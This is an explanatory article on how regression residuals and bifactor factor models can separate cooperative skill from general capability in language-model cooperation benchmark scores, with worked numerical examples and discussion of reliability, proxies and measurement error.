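# Separating cooperative skill from general capability in language model benchmark scores: residuals and bifactor models

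## Cooperation scores and the general factor they may reflect

A language model learns from large amounts of text to write text of its own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a model does. Most benchmarks test things like knowledge, mathematics or programming, but some test cooperation by putting models into negotiations, team games and situations where private gain conflicts with the good of the group. A model's result on a cooperation benchmark is its cooperation score. Interest in these benchmarks has grown as companies let models act as agents that deal with people and with other agents.

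A model that comes first on a negotiation benchmark may have cooperative skill, meaning that it can cooperate well when it is trying to, or it may simply be a strong model that would have come first on a law exam too. The second possibility deserves weight because models tend to score similarly across benchmarks, whether high or low. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found this pattern for 156 models on ten widely used tests. This shared tendency is called general capability, or g, after the general factor in human intelligence testing. Analysts estimate it from many tests.

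Regression and factor analysis can both remove g from a cooperation score. What remains depends heavily on what the score counted.

### What cooperation benchmarks count

Some benchmarks measure coordination success, meaning whether partners who want the same outcome manage to reach it. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) puts models into Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make onion soup. The pair has to put three onions into a cooker, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and deliver it, without getting in each other's way. The benchmark also includes Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and have to build five coloured sequences using a few hints. Partners share the score in both games, so neither gains by holding back, and a low score points to poor planning or a poor guess about the partner.

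Bargaining benchmarks score a model by the deal it gets. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1.00, so any price in between leaves both better off. In the paper's game, each side names a price and sends a message in every round. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two. If they reach no deal in six rounds, both get nothing. The $1.00 gap between the limits is the surplus, and a model's payoff is its share of that surplus. At a price of $1.30, the buyer gets 0.70 and the seller 0.30.

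This payoff rewards both reaching a deal, which benefits both sides, and getting a better price, which only shifts money between them, as when the price moves from $1.50 to $1.30 in the buyer's favor. A hard bargainer could therefore top the ranking with a skill that few people would call cooperative.

In a social dilemma, each player does better by holding back whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if nobody holds back. The usual score is how much the model contributes. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents, each running on a language model, 20 tokens per round. Whatever the agents put into a common pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and everyone in the pool gets an equal share of it. In a group of N, a player who contributes c tokens ends up with

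(20 − c) + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions added together) / N

When all seven players share one pool, each token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But if one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other six give everything, that player ends with about 47 and the others with about 27 each. A player who cares only about its own tokens and calculates correctly therefore contributes nothing, so a contribution of zero is not evidence that the model lacks ability. The full game also lets players join a group whose members can reward and punish one another, which changes the calculation.

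### A strong claim: the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, a NeurIPS paper by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), reports on a contest between agents and states that the method "measures general cooperative intelligence". That claim is much broader than a score on one game would support.

The argument for that phrase starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith and colleagues add a wide range of co-players and consider only settings in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. In those settings, an agent's own payoff, which the contest uses to rank agents, also measures its cooperation. The condition fails in a one-round public goods game because the free-rider earns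 the most.

Concordia is a text simulation in which agents write what they want to do, and a "game master" built on a language model decides what happens and describes the result. The contest used five settings: friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing short dilemmas. Sometimes copies of an entry made up most of the group, and sometimes a single copy joined a group of other agents. For the final evaluation, the organisers used scenarios that the entrants had not seen. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 is the best. Only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent.

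Every entry ran on the same model, Google's fairly small Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code around the model that handles things like memory and prompts. The organisers did this partly so that differences in model capability could not explain why one entry beat another. This works well for comparing scaffolds, but g does not vary with a single model, so the contest provides no evidence on whether a more capable model would do better both at Concordia and at everything else. "General" in the claim means breadth across partners and settings, not independence from g.

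Smith and colleagues offer some evidence that the benchmark tests cooperation in particular. Before the contest, the designers tagged each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that the scenarios test what they should. This support seems fairly weak, because a scenario that needs persuasion may also be longer or more confusing, and a small model would then do worse on it for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Smith and colleagues also attribute common failures, such as losing sight of the task, largely to limits of the underlying language model, and a generally stronger model would probably make fewer of those mistakes.

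### Cooperative skill and cooperative disposition

Cooperative skill is how well a model can cooperate when it tries to, while cooperative disposition is how much it chooses to cooperate when it could do otherwise. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes a similar distinction between an agent's capabilities, or what it is able to do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do.

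In a public goods game, a very capable model can score low on contribution because it works out that giving loses it tokens and decides to keep them, while a weak model can score high because it never notices the incentive. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that cooperation that comes from strategic incompetence, like the weak model's, could give false reassurance about safety. It also points out that making the scenarios more complex makes it harder to tell cooperativeness from generic reasoning ability.

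Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into formulas. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More θ always helps. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

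σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Up to a scaling factor, this makes success likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value, $15, and a model can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. Cooperation is plausibly similar on any benchmark that scores models by their results, because a model can do badly by always giving, which lets partners exploit it, or by never giving, which forfeits the joint gains.

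In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tried to measure capability and propensity separately in a small pilot. They wrote ten fictional local disputes, such as street parking versus bike lanes, and gave them to seven models from four families: Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Gemma 4B. One prompt asked for a fair compromise, which tests skill directly. Another asked for a persuasive statement for one side that was open about the other side's strongest concern. A pressure prompt asked for the sharpest possible framing, with brief caveats and little room for the opposition's concerns. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how accurately they represented dissenting groups.

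On the compromise task, which the paper reports only for the Claude models, the grade for representing dissent was 5.0. Moving from the open persuasive statement to the pressure prompt lowered that grade by an average of 1.67 points across all 70 pairings of model and dispute. Claude Sonnet and the smallest Qwen model both scored 2.7 under pressure, but without it Sonnet had scored 4.9 and Qwen 2.9. The score under pressure therefore does not distinguish a model that could do the task but stopped doing it from one that was never much good at it. Shah and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction to preserve opposing concerns. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 3.2 to 4.4, which suggests that the model still had most of the skill it seemed to lack.

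The pilot is limited because it covered only ten disputes, its main judge was itself a Claude model, and a user's wish for brief caveats is a different pressure from the temptation to defect in a game. Part of the drop may be obedience to the user. Still, a contribution score could be unrelated to g because developers trained their models to behave differently, even if no separate cooperative skill exists.

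### The statistical vocabulary

Nobody can observe the general factor, g, directly, so analysts measure a capability proxy instead. The proxy might be a score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, or an Arena rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of model answers. Some analysts use the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

Suppose five invented models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on an exam and 30, 45, 40, 60 and 55 on a cooperation benchmark. The cooperation scores have a mean of 46 and a variance, or average squared distance from the mean, of 114. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how closely they move together on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.86. Regression finds the straight line that best predicts one score from the other. Here it predicts a cooperation score of 46 at an exam score of 60, and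 0.65 more for each further exam point. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in cooperation scores that the exam scores predict, about 74%. Any cooperative ability separate from what the exam measures would have to show up in the other 26%, along with everything else the exam scores don't predict.

When analysts have scores from many benchmarks, they often assume a latent factor, a quantity that nobody measures directly but that they infer from how the scores rise and fall together. The general factor, g, is one example. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, a factor is usually said to "load" on a benchmark when the fitted statistical model has a significant positive coefficient linking the two. If g is the only factor that loads on cooperation benchmarks, they measure no separate ability.

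Some of the leftover variance is always noise. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variance reflects true differences and 30% is error. Error also weakens correlations. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured quantity cannot be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63 (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). A noisy negotiation benchmark will therefore correlate only weakly with an exam, even if both measure the same ability, and can be mistaken for a test of a different one.

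These quantities all describe differences between models, so each model is one data point, however many games it plays. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 53,000 tests of whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating, run on only 13 models. Extra games make each model's score more reliable, but a correlation across the models would still rest on 13 data points.

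Even 13 may overstate the number of independent models. Models in the same family come from one developer and share data, architecture, weights or training recipe, and they may score alike for that reason alone. Of the 13, 11 are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, and six of those are versions of Google's Gemma. Models in the same family do not always behave alike, though. When Shah and colleagues asked models to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed, Claude Haiku refused or redirected the request in all ten disputes, while Claude Sonnet did so in two.

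### Two separate questions

Someone choosing a model to negotiate supply contracts needs to know how well it cooperates. A raw cooperation score can measure this if the benchmark resembles the job, and it hardly matters to the buyer whether general capability (g) or a specific bargaining skill produced the score.

Researchers who claim that a cooperation benchmark measures a distinct ability need to know whether its scores carry information that capability scores lack. Developers need to know this too when deciding whether to run the benchmark alongside the usual capability tests. A single model's results can't answer the question, because it depends on how the two scores vary across many models.

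Raw cooperation scores and residuals can rank models differently. Among the five invented models, the one with an exam score of 50 scores 45 on cooperation, above the 39.5 that the regression line predicts. The one with an exam score of 80 scores 55, below its predicted 59. The second model is still the better choice for anyone who wants a partner that cooperates well, because its cooperation score is higher.

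## How regression residuals are computed and what they contain

### The calculation

The five invented models are enough to show how the method works. Call them Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, in order of exam score. The exam score is the capability proxy, G, and the cooperation score is C. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, picks the intercept a and slope b that make the squared prediction errors add up to as little as possible. Here a is 7 and b is 0.65. Each model's residual score is

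e = C − (a + bG)

Ash's residual is 30 − (7 + 0.65 × 40) = −3. Birch's is 5.5, Cedar's −6, Elm's 7.5 and Fir's −4. Least squares residuals add up to zero and are uncorrelated with the exam scores. A residual therefore compares a model only with the other models in the sample. Adding a sixth model would move the line and change the first five residuals.

The residual is uncorrelated with G, but it still correlates with the raw cooperation score C. That correlation is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between C and G. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in dementia research, where people count as resilient if their memory is better than their brain scan predicts. Among 839 people, memory correlated 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's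 disease. The resilience residual therefore correlated 0.83 with memory itself, so anything associated with good memory also seemed to be associated with resilience.

Regressing out general capability can also leave cooperation scores almost unchanged. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds, and the performance of eight models correlated only 0.16 with their Arena ratings. Regressing those scores on the ratings would produce residuals that correlate 0.99 with the raw scores.

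### Partial correlation and the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

Most analysts want to know whether cooperation scores go along with some other measure Y, such as a model's success rate in team projects, once general capability is out of the way. The partial correlation answers this using the three ordinary correlations:

r(CY·G) = (r_CY − r_CG × r_YG) / √((1 − r_CG²)(1 − r_YG²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that C and Y would have if G were their only link. The denominator rescales the result to account for the variance that G explains in each. Regressing C and Y separately on G and correlating the residuals gives the same number. If C and Y correlate 0.7, C and G correlate 0.8, and Y and G correlate 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.43, or about 0.33.

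Its square, 0.11, is the share of Y's *remaining* variance that C explains. The squared semi-partial correlation is the corresponding share of Y's total variance, which is only 0.05 in the example. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains this distinction. A reader who sees "11% of the variance" should check which variance the figure refers to.

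By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient on C in a multiple regression of Y on C and G equals the slope from regressing Y on e, the residual of C. Replacing Y with its own residual gives the same slope. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualizing the predictor is crucial, but residualizing the outcome is not.

*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result to Yule in 1907 and notes that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about how the data were generated. It therefore holds whether or not the residual measures cooperative skill. When Elman and colleagues predicted memory decline from their resilience residual, its coefficient was exactly the one memory had in a regression that also included hippocampal volume. The residual was memory with volume held fixed, so calling it resilience added no information.

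Only the coefficient carries over automatically. The second regression doesn't account for the intercept and slope estimated in the first, so its usual standard error, which measures uncertainty in the coefficient, is too small. With 13 models and one proxy, it is about 9% too small.

### When the residual becomes the outcome

The trouble starts when analysts compute residual cooperation scores and then look for what explains them. They might regress the residuals on a feature X, such as the amount of reinforcement learning in a model's training. This breaks the rule above, because they have residualized the outcome and left the predictor as it was. Wherever X overlaps with G, the first step has already given the shared part to G. The two-step slope is then

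correct slope × (1 − r_XG²)

A training feature that correlates 0.8 with general capability would show only 36% of its real effect.

In *Generated Independent*, Masschelein simulated the problem with 1,000 observations and a predictor and control built to correlate at 0.5. A single regression with both gave a slope of 1.294. Residualizing only the outcome gave 0.938, which is 72% of that and close to the 75% expected from the formula. Residualizing both sides gave 1.294 again. When Masschelein added a third variable negatively related to the other two, residualizing only the outcome instead overestimated the slope, averaging 1.10 against 1.02 across 1,000 simulated datasets.

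Researchers in other fields have often made this mistake. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticised ecologists for analysing residuals instead of using multiple regression. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, examined four common settings in accounting research and found significant bias in many of them, leading to both false and missed findings.

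Comparing groups by their average residuals has the same flaw. According to *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001), 8% of the papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999 analysed residuals in this way. Ranking developers by their models' average residual cooperation would repeat the mistake, because developers differ in how capable their models are. Including developer and G in the same regression avoids it.

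### What is left in a residual

A cooperation score C combines general capability, a part specific to the benchmark, and measurement error. The capability proxy G has the same structure, with its own specific part and error. Subtracting bG from C removes general capability only as well as G measures it, and adds G's specific part and error, multiplied by −b. The residual therefore contains any specific skill, along with luck in the games, errors in the proxy, and any curvature in the relationship between C and G that a straight line misses.

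The specific part need not be skill either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that, across 25 models, cooperation rates depended more on the developer than on size, reasoning capability or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models 1.5% to 6.3%. Subtracting the score predicted from capability would leave most of such a gap, which looks much more like a difference in cooperative disposition that came from training than a difference in cooperative skill.

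An error in one model's proxy score can distort the residuals of other models too. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares 16 models but excludes the scores of two, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-12b, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the scoring program seemed to have failed to pick out their answers. Suppose the same error lowers Elm's exam score from 70 to 40. Elm's residual rises from 7.5 to about 17. The slope also falls from 0.65 to 0.21, which lowers the score that the line predicts for strong models. As a result, Fir's residual rises from −4 to almost +4, and Fir appears to cooperate better than its capability predicts, even though its own scores were measured correctly.

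### The reliability of a residual

How much of a residual is noise depends on three numbers: the reliability of the cooperation score, the reliability of the proxy and the correlation r between them. Rescale both scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The slope is then r, so the residual is C − rG and its variance is 1 − r². The error in C contributes 1 − rel_C to that variance. The error in G passes through the multiplication by r, so it contributes r²(1 − rel_G). If the two errors are unrelated they simply add, and the reliability of the residual is

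1 − [(1 − rel_C) + r²(1 − rel_G)] / (1 − r²)

Suppose a cooperation score has a reliability of 0.85 and the proxy has a reliability of 0.95, both good figures. At r = 0.8, the residual's error variance is 0.15 + 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.182 and its total variance is 0.36, so its reliability is about 0.49. At r = 0.9, the error variance is 0.1905 and the total variance is 0.19, so the reliability is about zero. The reliability falls because the total variance nearly halves while the error variance hardly changes.

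| Correlation of C with G | Residual reliability when rel_C = 0.85 | Residual reliability when rel_C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | about 0 | 0.52 |

(The proxy has a reliability of 0.95 throughout.)

The value reaches zero near 0.9 because two tests with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 that measure exactly the same thing should correlate √(0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.90. At that observed correlation, the two scores have no stable difference for a residual to measure. At an observed correlation of 0.8, the error-free scores would correlate about 0.89.

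The last column of the table is somewhat encouraging because longer testing can raise the reliability of the cooperation score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates reliability to test length, going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes about 3.4 times as many comparable games. Most benchmarks can add these games at little expense. However, more games don't reduce errors in the proxy or increase the number of models.

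Psychologists have long known the same problem from difference scores, which subtract one measurement from another. The reliability of a difference generally falls as its two components become more correlated (*Beyond classical metrics*, 2026). Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, describe this problem in tests of how well people suppress a habitual response. They measured how much a mismatched numeral slows students down, for example when the screen shows three 2s and the student has to answer "three". The usual score is the reaction time with mismatched numerals minus the reaction time without them, and it tends to be much less reliable than the two times themselves. Khng and Lee therefore also computed regression residuals, but by the formula above, a residual has the same weakness whenever the two times are closely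 correlated.

Low reliability matters most when people use residuals to single out individual models. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, considered schools that looked for pupils who had gained more than their first test predicted. These pupils might have a valuable quality that the first test missed, or they might have had a bad first day or a lucky second one. Cronbach and Furby thought it very hard to rule out luck, which could also explain Elm's residual of 7.5.

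### Confounding that a noisy proxy leaves behind

Measurement error in C weakens the residual's correlations, but error in G can create spurious ones, which is worse for anyone trying to show that cooperation is a separate ability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and pool drownings. Both rise in hot weather, so the correlation between them should vanish once an analyst controls for temperature.

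In a simulated set of 120 days, ice cream sales and drownings correlated 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. The ratings removed only part of the effect of heat, and the rest looked like an effect of ice cream. This false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

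Cooperation benchmarks can produce the same illusion. Suppose a cooperation score C and an outcome Y, perhaps a second cooperation benchmark, each load 0.8 on true g and have nothing else in common. They correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and controlling for g itself would leave zero. Now control for a proxy with a reliability of 0.8. It correlates 0.8 × √0.8 = 0.716 with each score, and the partial correlation is

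(0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.26

With a proxy reliability of 0.95, the same steps give a correlation of 0.08 between the two residuals. At a reliability of 0.8, the residual cooperation score still correlates 0.23 with g, which the regression was supposed to remove. The two residuals would appear to share a modest common ability, and a researcher hoping to find a cooperation factor could easily mistake it for one.

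In this calculation, reliability means the share of the proxy's variance that comes from g, which is a stricter standard than run-to-run stability. A large exam may give nearly the same score on every run even though part of that score comes from memorised facts or skill at multiple choice. An exam that loads 0.9 on g has an effective reliability of 0.81, however many questions it contains, so the 0.26 case is probably closer to ordinary practice than the 0.08 case.

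More data makes this mistake more likely to pass a significance test. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the actual false alarm rate of a test meant to have a rate of 5%. With 30 cases, correlations of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8, the rate was 7%. With 30,000 cases it was 25%, even though the correlations were only 0.2. A larger sample makes the biased estimate more precise, so it is more likely to reach significance. For the same reason, a leftover partial correlation of 0.26 reaches conventional significance with a little under 60 models, although small samples bring errors of their own.

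Westfall and Yarkoni also found that two noisy measures of one thing will often each predict an outcome while the other is held fixed. Researchers often use this result as a test of whether two scores measure separate things, and benchmark designers want to make a similar argument. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 cases, this test wrongly found two constructs more than 65% of the time. So if an exam score and a cooperation score both help to predict success in team projects, that alone does not show that cooperation is a separate ability.

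### Scores with a ceiling

A straight line also causes problems when scores cannot go above 100%. Anselmi, Colledani and Robusto (2019) point out in *A Comparison of Classical and Modern Measures of Internal Consistency* that raw test scores do not increase linearly with the underlying ability. Near the ceiling, a large gain in ability adds only a few points.

Suppose another five models have g levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their success rate on a cooperation benchmark depends only on g, following the S-shaped curve σ. They score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The best-fitting straight line predicts 57% for the weakest model and an impossible 105% for the strongest. The residuals are about −7, +4, +7, +2 and −6 points. They make the middle model seem unusually good at cooperation for its level of g and the strongest model unusually bad, even though the scores depend only on g.

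The usual fix is to fit a curve or transform the scores first. The log-odds transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Rasch models, which estimate ability and question difficulty together from individual answers, also put models on a linear scale. But the log-odds transformation stretches the ends of the range. Going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a single lucky game can greatly change the transformed score near the ceiling.

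Choosing the shape of the curve in advance is safer than selecting it from the data. Cronbach and Furby warned that samples of practical size rarely give usable estimates of nonlinear relationships, and a few dozen language models is a small sample. If a score peaks at a moderate level of some disposition, as in the propensity formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a curve that only rises will also give misleading residuals.

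### Choosing the proxy

The residual is the part of the cooperation score that the proxy does not predict, so a different proxy gives a different ranking. Suppose the five original models have 8, 16, 32, 128 and 64 billion parameters. Analysts usually take the logarithm of parameter counts because model sizes differ by large multiples. Regressing the cooperation score on this logarithm gives an increase of 7 points for each doubling in size.

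| Model | Exam score | Parameters (billions) | Cooperation score | Residual from exam | Residual from log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 8 | 30 | −3 | −2 |
| Birch | 50 | 16 | 45 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Cedar | 60 | 32 | 40 | −6 | −6 |
| Elm | 70 | 128 | 60 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Fir | 80 | 64 | 55 | −4 | 2 |

Elm has the best residual when the proxy is the exam, but only an average one when the proxy is model size. The same change moves Fir from fourth place to second. Both columns are valid, since one compares models with similar exam results and the other compares models of similar size. Anyone who reports that Elm cooperates better than expected therefore has to say which proxy they used.

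A single benchmark is easy to obtain and understand, but its specific content and scoring faults directly affect the residual. Using one may also shrink the sample if some models weren't tested on it. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, all 16 models had scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that preceded MMLU-Pro, but only the eight with at least 4 billion parameters were tested on GSM8K.

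Arena ratings cover many kinds of requests, and because they depend on human votes, they are harder to game with memorised exam questions. But people may also vote for friendly, considerate answers, and those qualities could be part of what a cooperation benchmark is meant to detect. Controlling for the rating could then remove some cooperative disposition along with g.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of g, even though it has almost no measurement error. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in g because of their training data or training length, and those differences end up in the residual. Developers of closed models often don't publish parameter counts. Within one model family, many other properties also increase with size. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* interprets correlations among its Qwen3.5 models as movement along a shared scaling axis, not as evidence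 that its measure predicts capability beyond parameter count or depth.

The first principal component is usually the best of the common measures of general capability. It is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of their variance as a single number can. Errors specific to one benchmark partly cancel in the sum. The component still depends on which benchmarks are included, so if most are mathematics tests, it will be close to a mathematics score. The sum must exclude the cooperation benchmark, because otherwise the analyst would be using cooperation scores to predict cooperation scores.

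It seems sensible to report residuals from more than one proxy and to trust only the findings that hold across them. Birch does well and Cedar badly under both proxies in the table, so the evidence about them is slightly better than the evidence about Elm. However, the agreement may also come from errors in the cooperation scores, which both columns share.

### Modelling the measurement error

Ordinary regression treats the proxy G as if it were g, so changing proxies does not remove the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat g as unobserved and the proxy as g plus error. With only one proxy, the analyst must supply its reliability. The model then treats a share of the proxy's variance, equal to one minus the reliability, as noise and corrects the proxy's correlations upward to match.

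In the earlier example, the proxy's correlation with each score was 0.716. Dividing by the square root of the proxy's reliability, √0.8, restores the true value of 0.8, and the partial correlation falls from 0.26 to zero. This works only if the assumed reliability is right. If the analyst assumes 0.95 when the true reliability is 0.8, the partial correlation is still 0.22. If the analyst assumes 0.7, it becomes −0.34, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that, with g held constant, models that do well on one cooperation benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

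Westfall and Yarkoni therefore advise running the model over a range of assumed reliabilities and reporting where the conclusion changes. They did this with personality data from 604 people, using agreeableness scales from two questionnaires, to test whether each scale predicted drug use when the model held the other fixed. Both did only if the scales had reliabilities of at least 0.92. The estimates from the data were 0.73 and 0.79, whereas an ordinary regression implicitly assumes a reliability of 1.

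The correction can't improve the ranking without measurements in addition to the two scores. Cronbach and Furby showed that when only one predictor is available, the best estimate of the error-free residual is the raw residual shrunk proportionally toward zero, which leaves the order unchanged.

Accounting for measurement error also requires more cases. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a confounder strongly related to both the predictor and the outcome, and estimated the sample size needed to detect a real partial correlation of 0.3 80% of the time. This took about 80 cases when the confounder was measured perfectly, about 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and about 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.1, the first two figures rose to about 800 and 1,600. Studies of language models rarely include even 80 models, so researchers will often be unable to tell whether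 a separate cooperative skill exists, even with a careful analysis.

When each ability has several benchmarks, the analyst does not have to guess their reliabilities, because a factor model can estimate the error from how closely the benchmarks agree.

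## How bifactor and hierarchical models split a score

Suppose analysts test many language models on nine benchmarks, three each for knowledge, reasoning and cooperation. They then fit a factor model to the 36 correlations among the nine scores to find a few unobserved factors that could have produced them. If the cooperation scores correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest, they share something besides general capability (g). Higher-order and bifactor models both separate that shared part from g, but they connect g to the tests differently.

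### The two models

In a higher-order model, g affects an ability such as cooperation, and that ability affects the test scores. For test j in group k,

score_j = λ_j F_k + ε_j

F_k = γ_k g + δ_k

F_k is the ability that the tests in group k share, λ_j is test j's loading on F_k, and γ_k is the loading of F_k on g. δ_k is the part of F_k that g does not explain, and ε_j is whatever affects only test j, including measurement error. The scores, the abilities and g all have mean 0 and variance 1, and g, δ_k and ε_j are uncorrelated.

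In the path diagram, arrows lead from g at the top to knowledge, reasoning and cooperation, and from each of those abilities to its three tests. No arrow runs directly from g to a test. A short arrow into each ability represents δ_k, and one into each test represents ε_j.

In a bifactor model, every test depends directly on g:

score_j = a_j g + b_j S_k + ε_j

S_k is the specific factor for group k. It has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with g and the other specific factors. In the diagram, the nine tests are in a row, with g above them and an arrow from g to each test. The three specific factors are below the row, each with arrows to its own three tests. No line connects any two factors.

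Holzinger and Swineford introduced the bifactor model in 1937. Researchers rarely used it for the next seventy years, according to *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* (Eid, Krumm and colleagues, 2018), but it has since become a standard tool for separating general from specific abilities.

In the higher-order diagram, a generally stronger language model does better at Hanabi and at haggling because g raises its overall cooperative ability. In the bifactor diagram, g could help a great deal in Hanabi, which demands long chains of deduction, and much less in a simple haggling game. The bifactor version seems more plausible for cooperation benchmarks because they require such different amounts of planning and reading.

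### The Schmid-Leiman transformation

Inserting the second higher-order equation into the first gives

score_j = λ_j γ_k g + λ_j δ_k + ε_j

which has the same form as the bifactor equation. Schmid and Leiman published this transformation in 1957. Because δ_k has a variance of 1 − γ_k², rescaling it to a variance of 1 gives the bifactor loadings

a_j = λ_j γ_k and b_j = λ_j √(1 − γ_k²)

Suppose each of the three cooperation tests loads 0.8 on the cooperation factor, which loads 0.9 on g. Each test then loads 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on g and 0.8 × √0.19, or about 0.35, on the specific factor. Squaring these loadings, g explains 52% of the variance in a single test and the specific factor explains 12%, while the remaining 36% is unique to the test.

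The ratio of the two loadings, a_j / b_j, is γ_k / √(1 − γ_k²), or about 2.1 in the example. It does not depend on λ_j, so it is the same for every test in the group, a property called the proportionality constraint. A cooperation test that loads only 0.5 on the cooperation factor would load 0.45 on g and 0.22 on the specific factor, again a ratio of about 2.1. A bifactor model has no such constraint, so one cooperation test can load 0.8 on g and 0.2 on the specific factor while another loads 0.5 on both.

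Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that higher-order models are a special case of bifactor models. With the same groups of tests, a bifactor model can reproduce any pattern of correlations that a higher-order model can, but the reverse is not true. They also showed that adding direct paths from g to the tests in the higher-order model makes the two equivalent. With nine tests in three groups, the bifactor model has 18 loadings to estimate and the higher-order model has 12. If real tests break the higher-order model's constraint, that model fits worse, and the misfit depends strongly on how badly they break it (*On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model*).

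### Omega hierarchical

People usually report a benchmark suite as one total, so it helps to know how much of the total comes from g. Loadings on a shared factor add up before squaring, because that factor moves all the tests together. Unique parts are unrelated, so only their variances add. For the sum of the three cooperation scores,

- g contributes (3 × 0.72)² = 4.67
- the specific factor contributes (3 × 0.35)², or 1.09 before rounding the loading
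- the unique parts contribute 3 × 0.36 = 1.08

The total variance is 6.84, of which about 68% is general, 16% specific and 16% unique to single tests. Omega hierarchical is the general share, here 0.68:

omega hierarchical = (sum of the loadings on g)² / variance of the total score

Adding the specific share gives 0.84, which is the reliability of the summed score if the unique parts are all error. *Evaluating bifactor models* recommends reporting omega coefficients because researchers who use these models have usually emphasised fit and neglected the coefficients. Their values depend on which benchmarks are summed. An omega hierarchical for all nine benchmarks would show how well the overall average reflects g, but it could be high even if the cooperation tests share a lot of variance that g does not explain.

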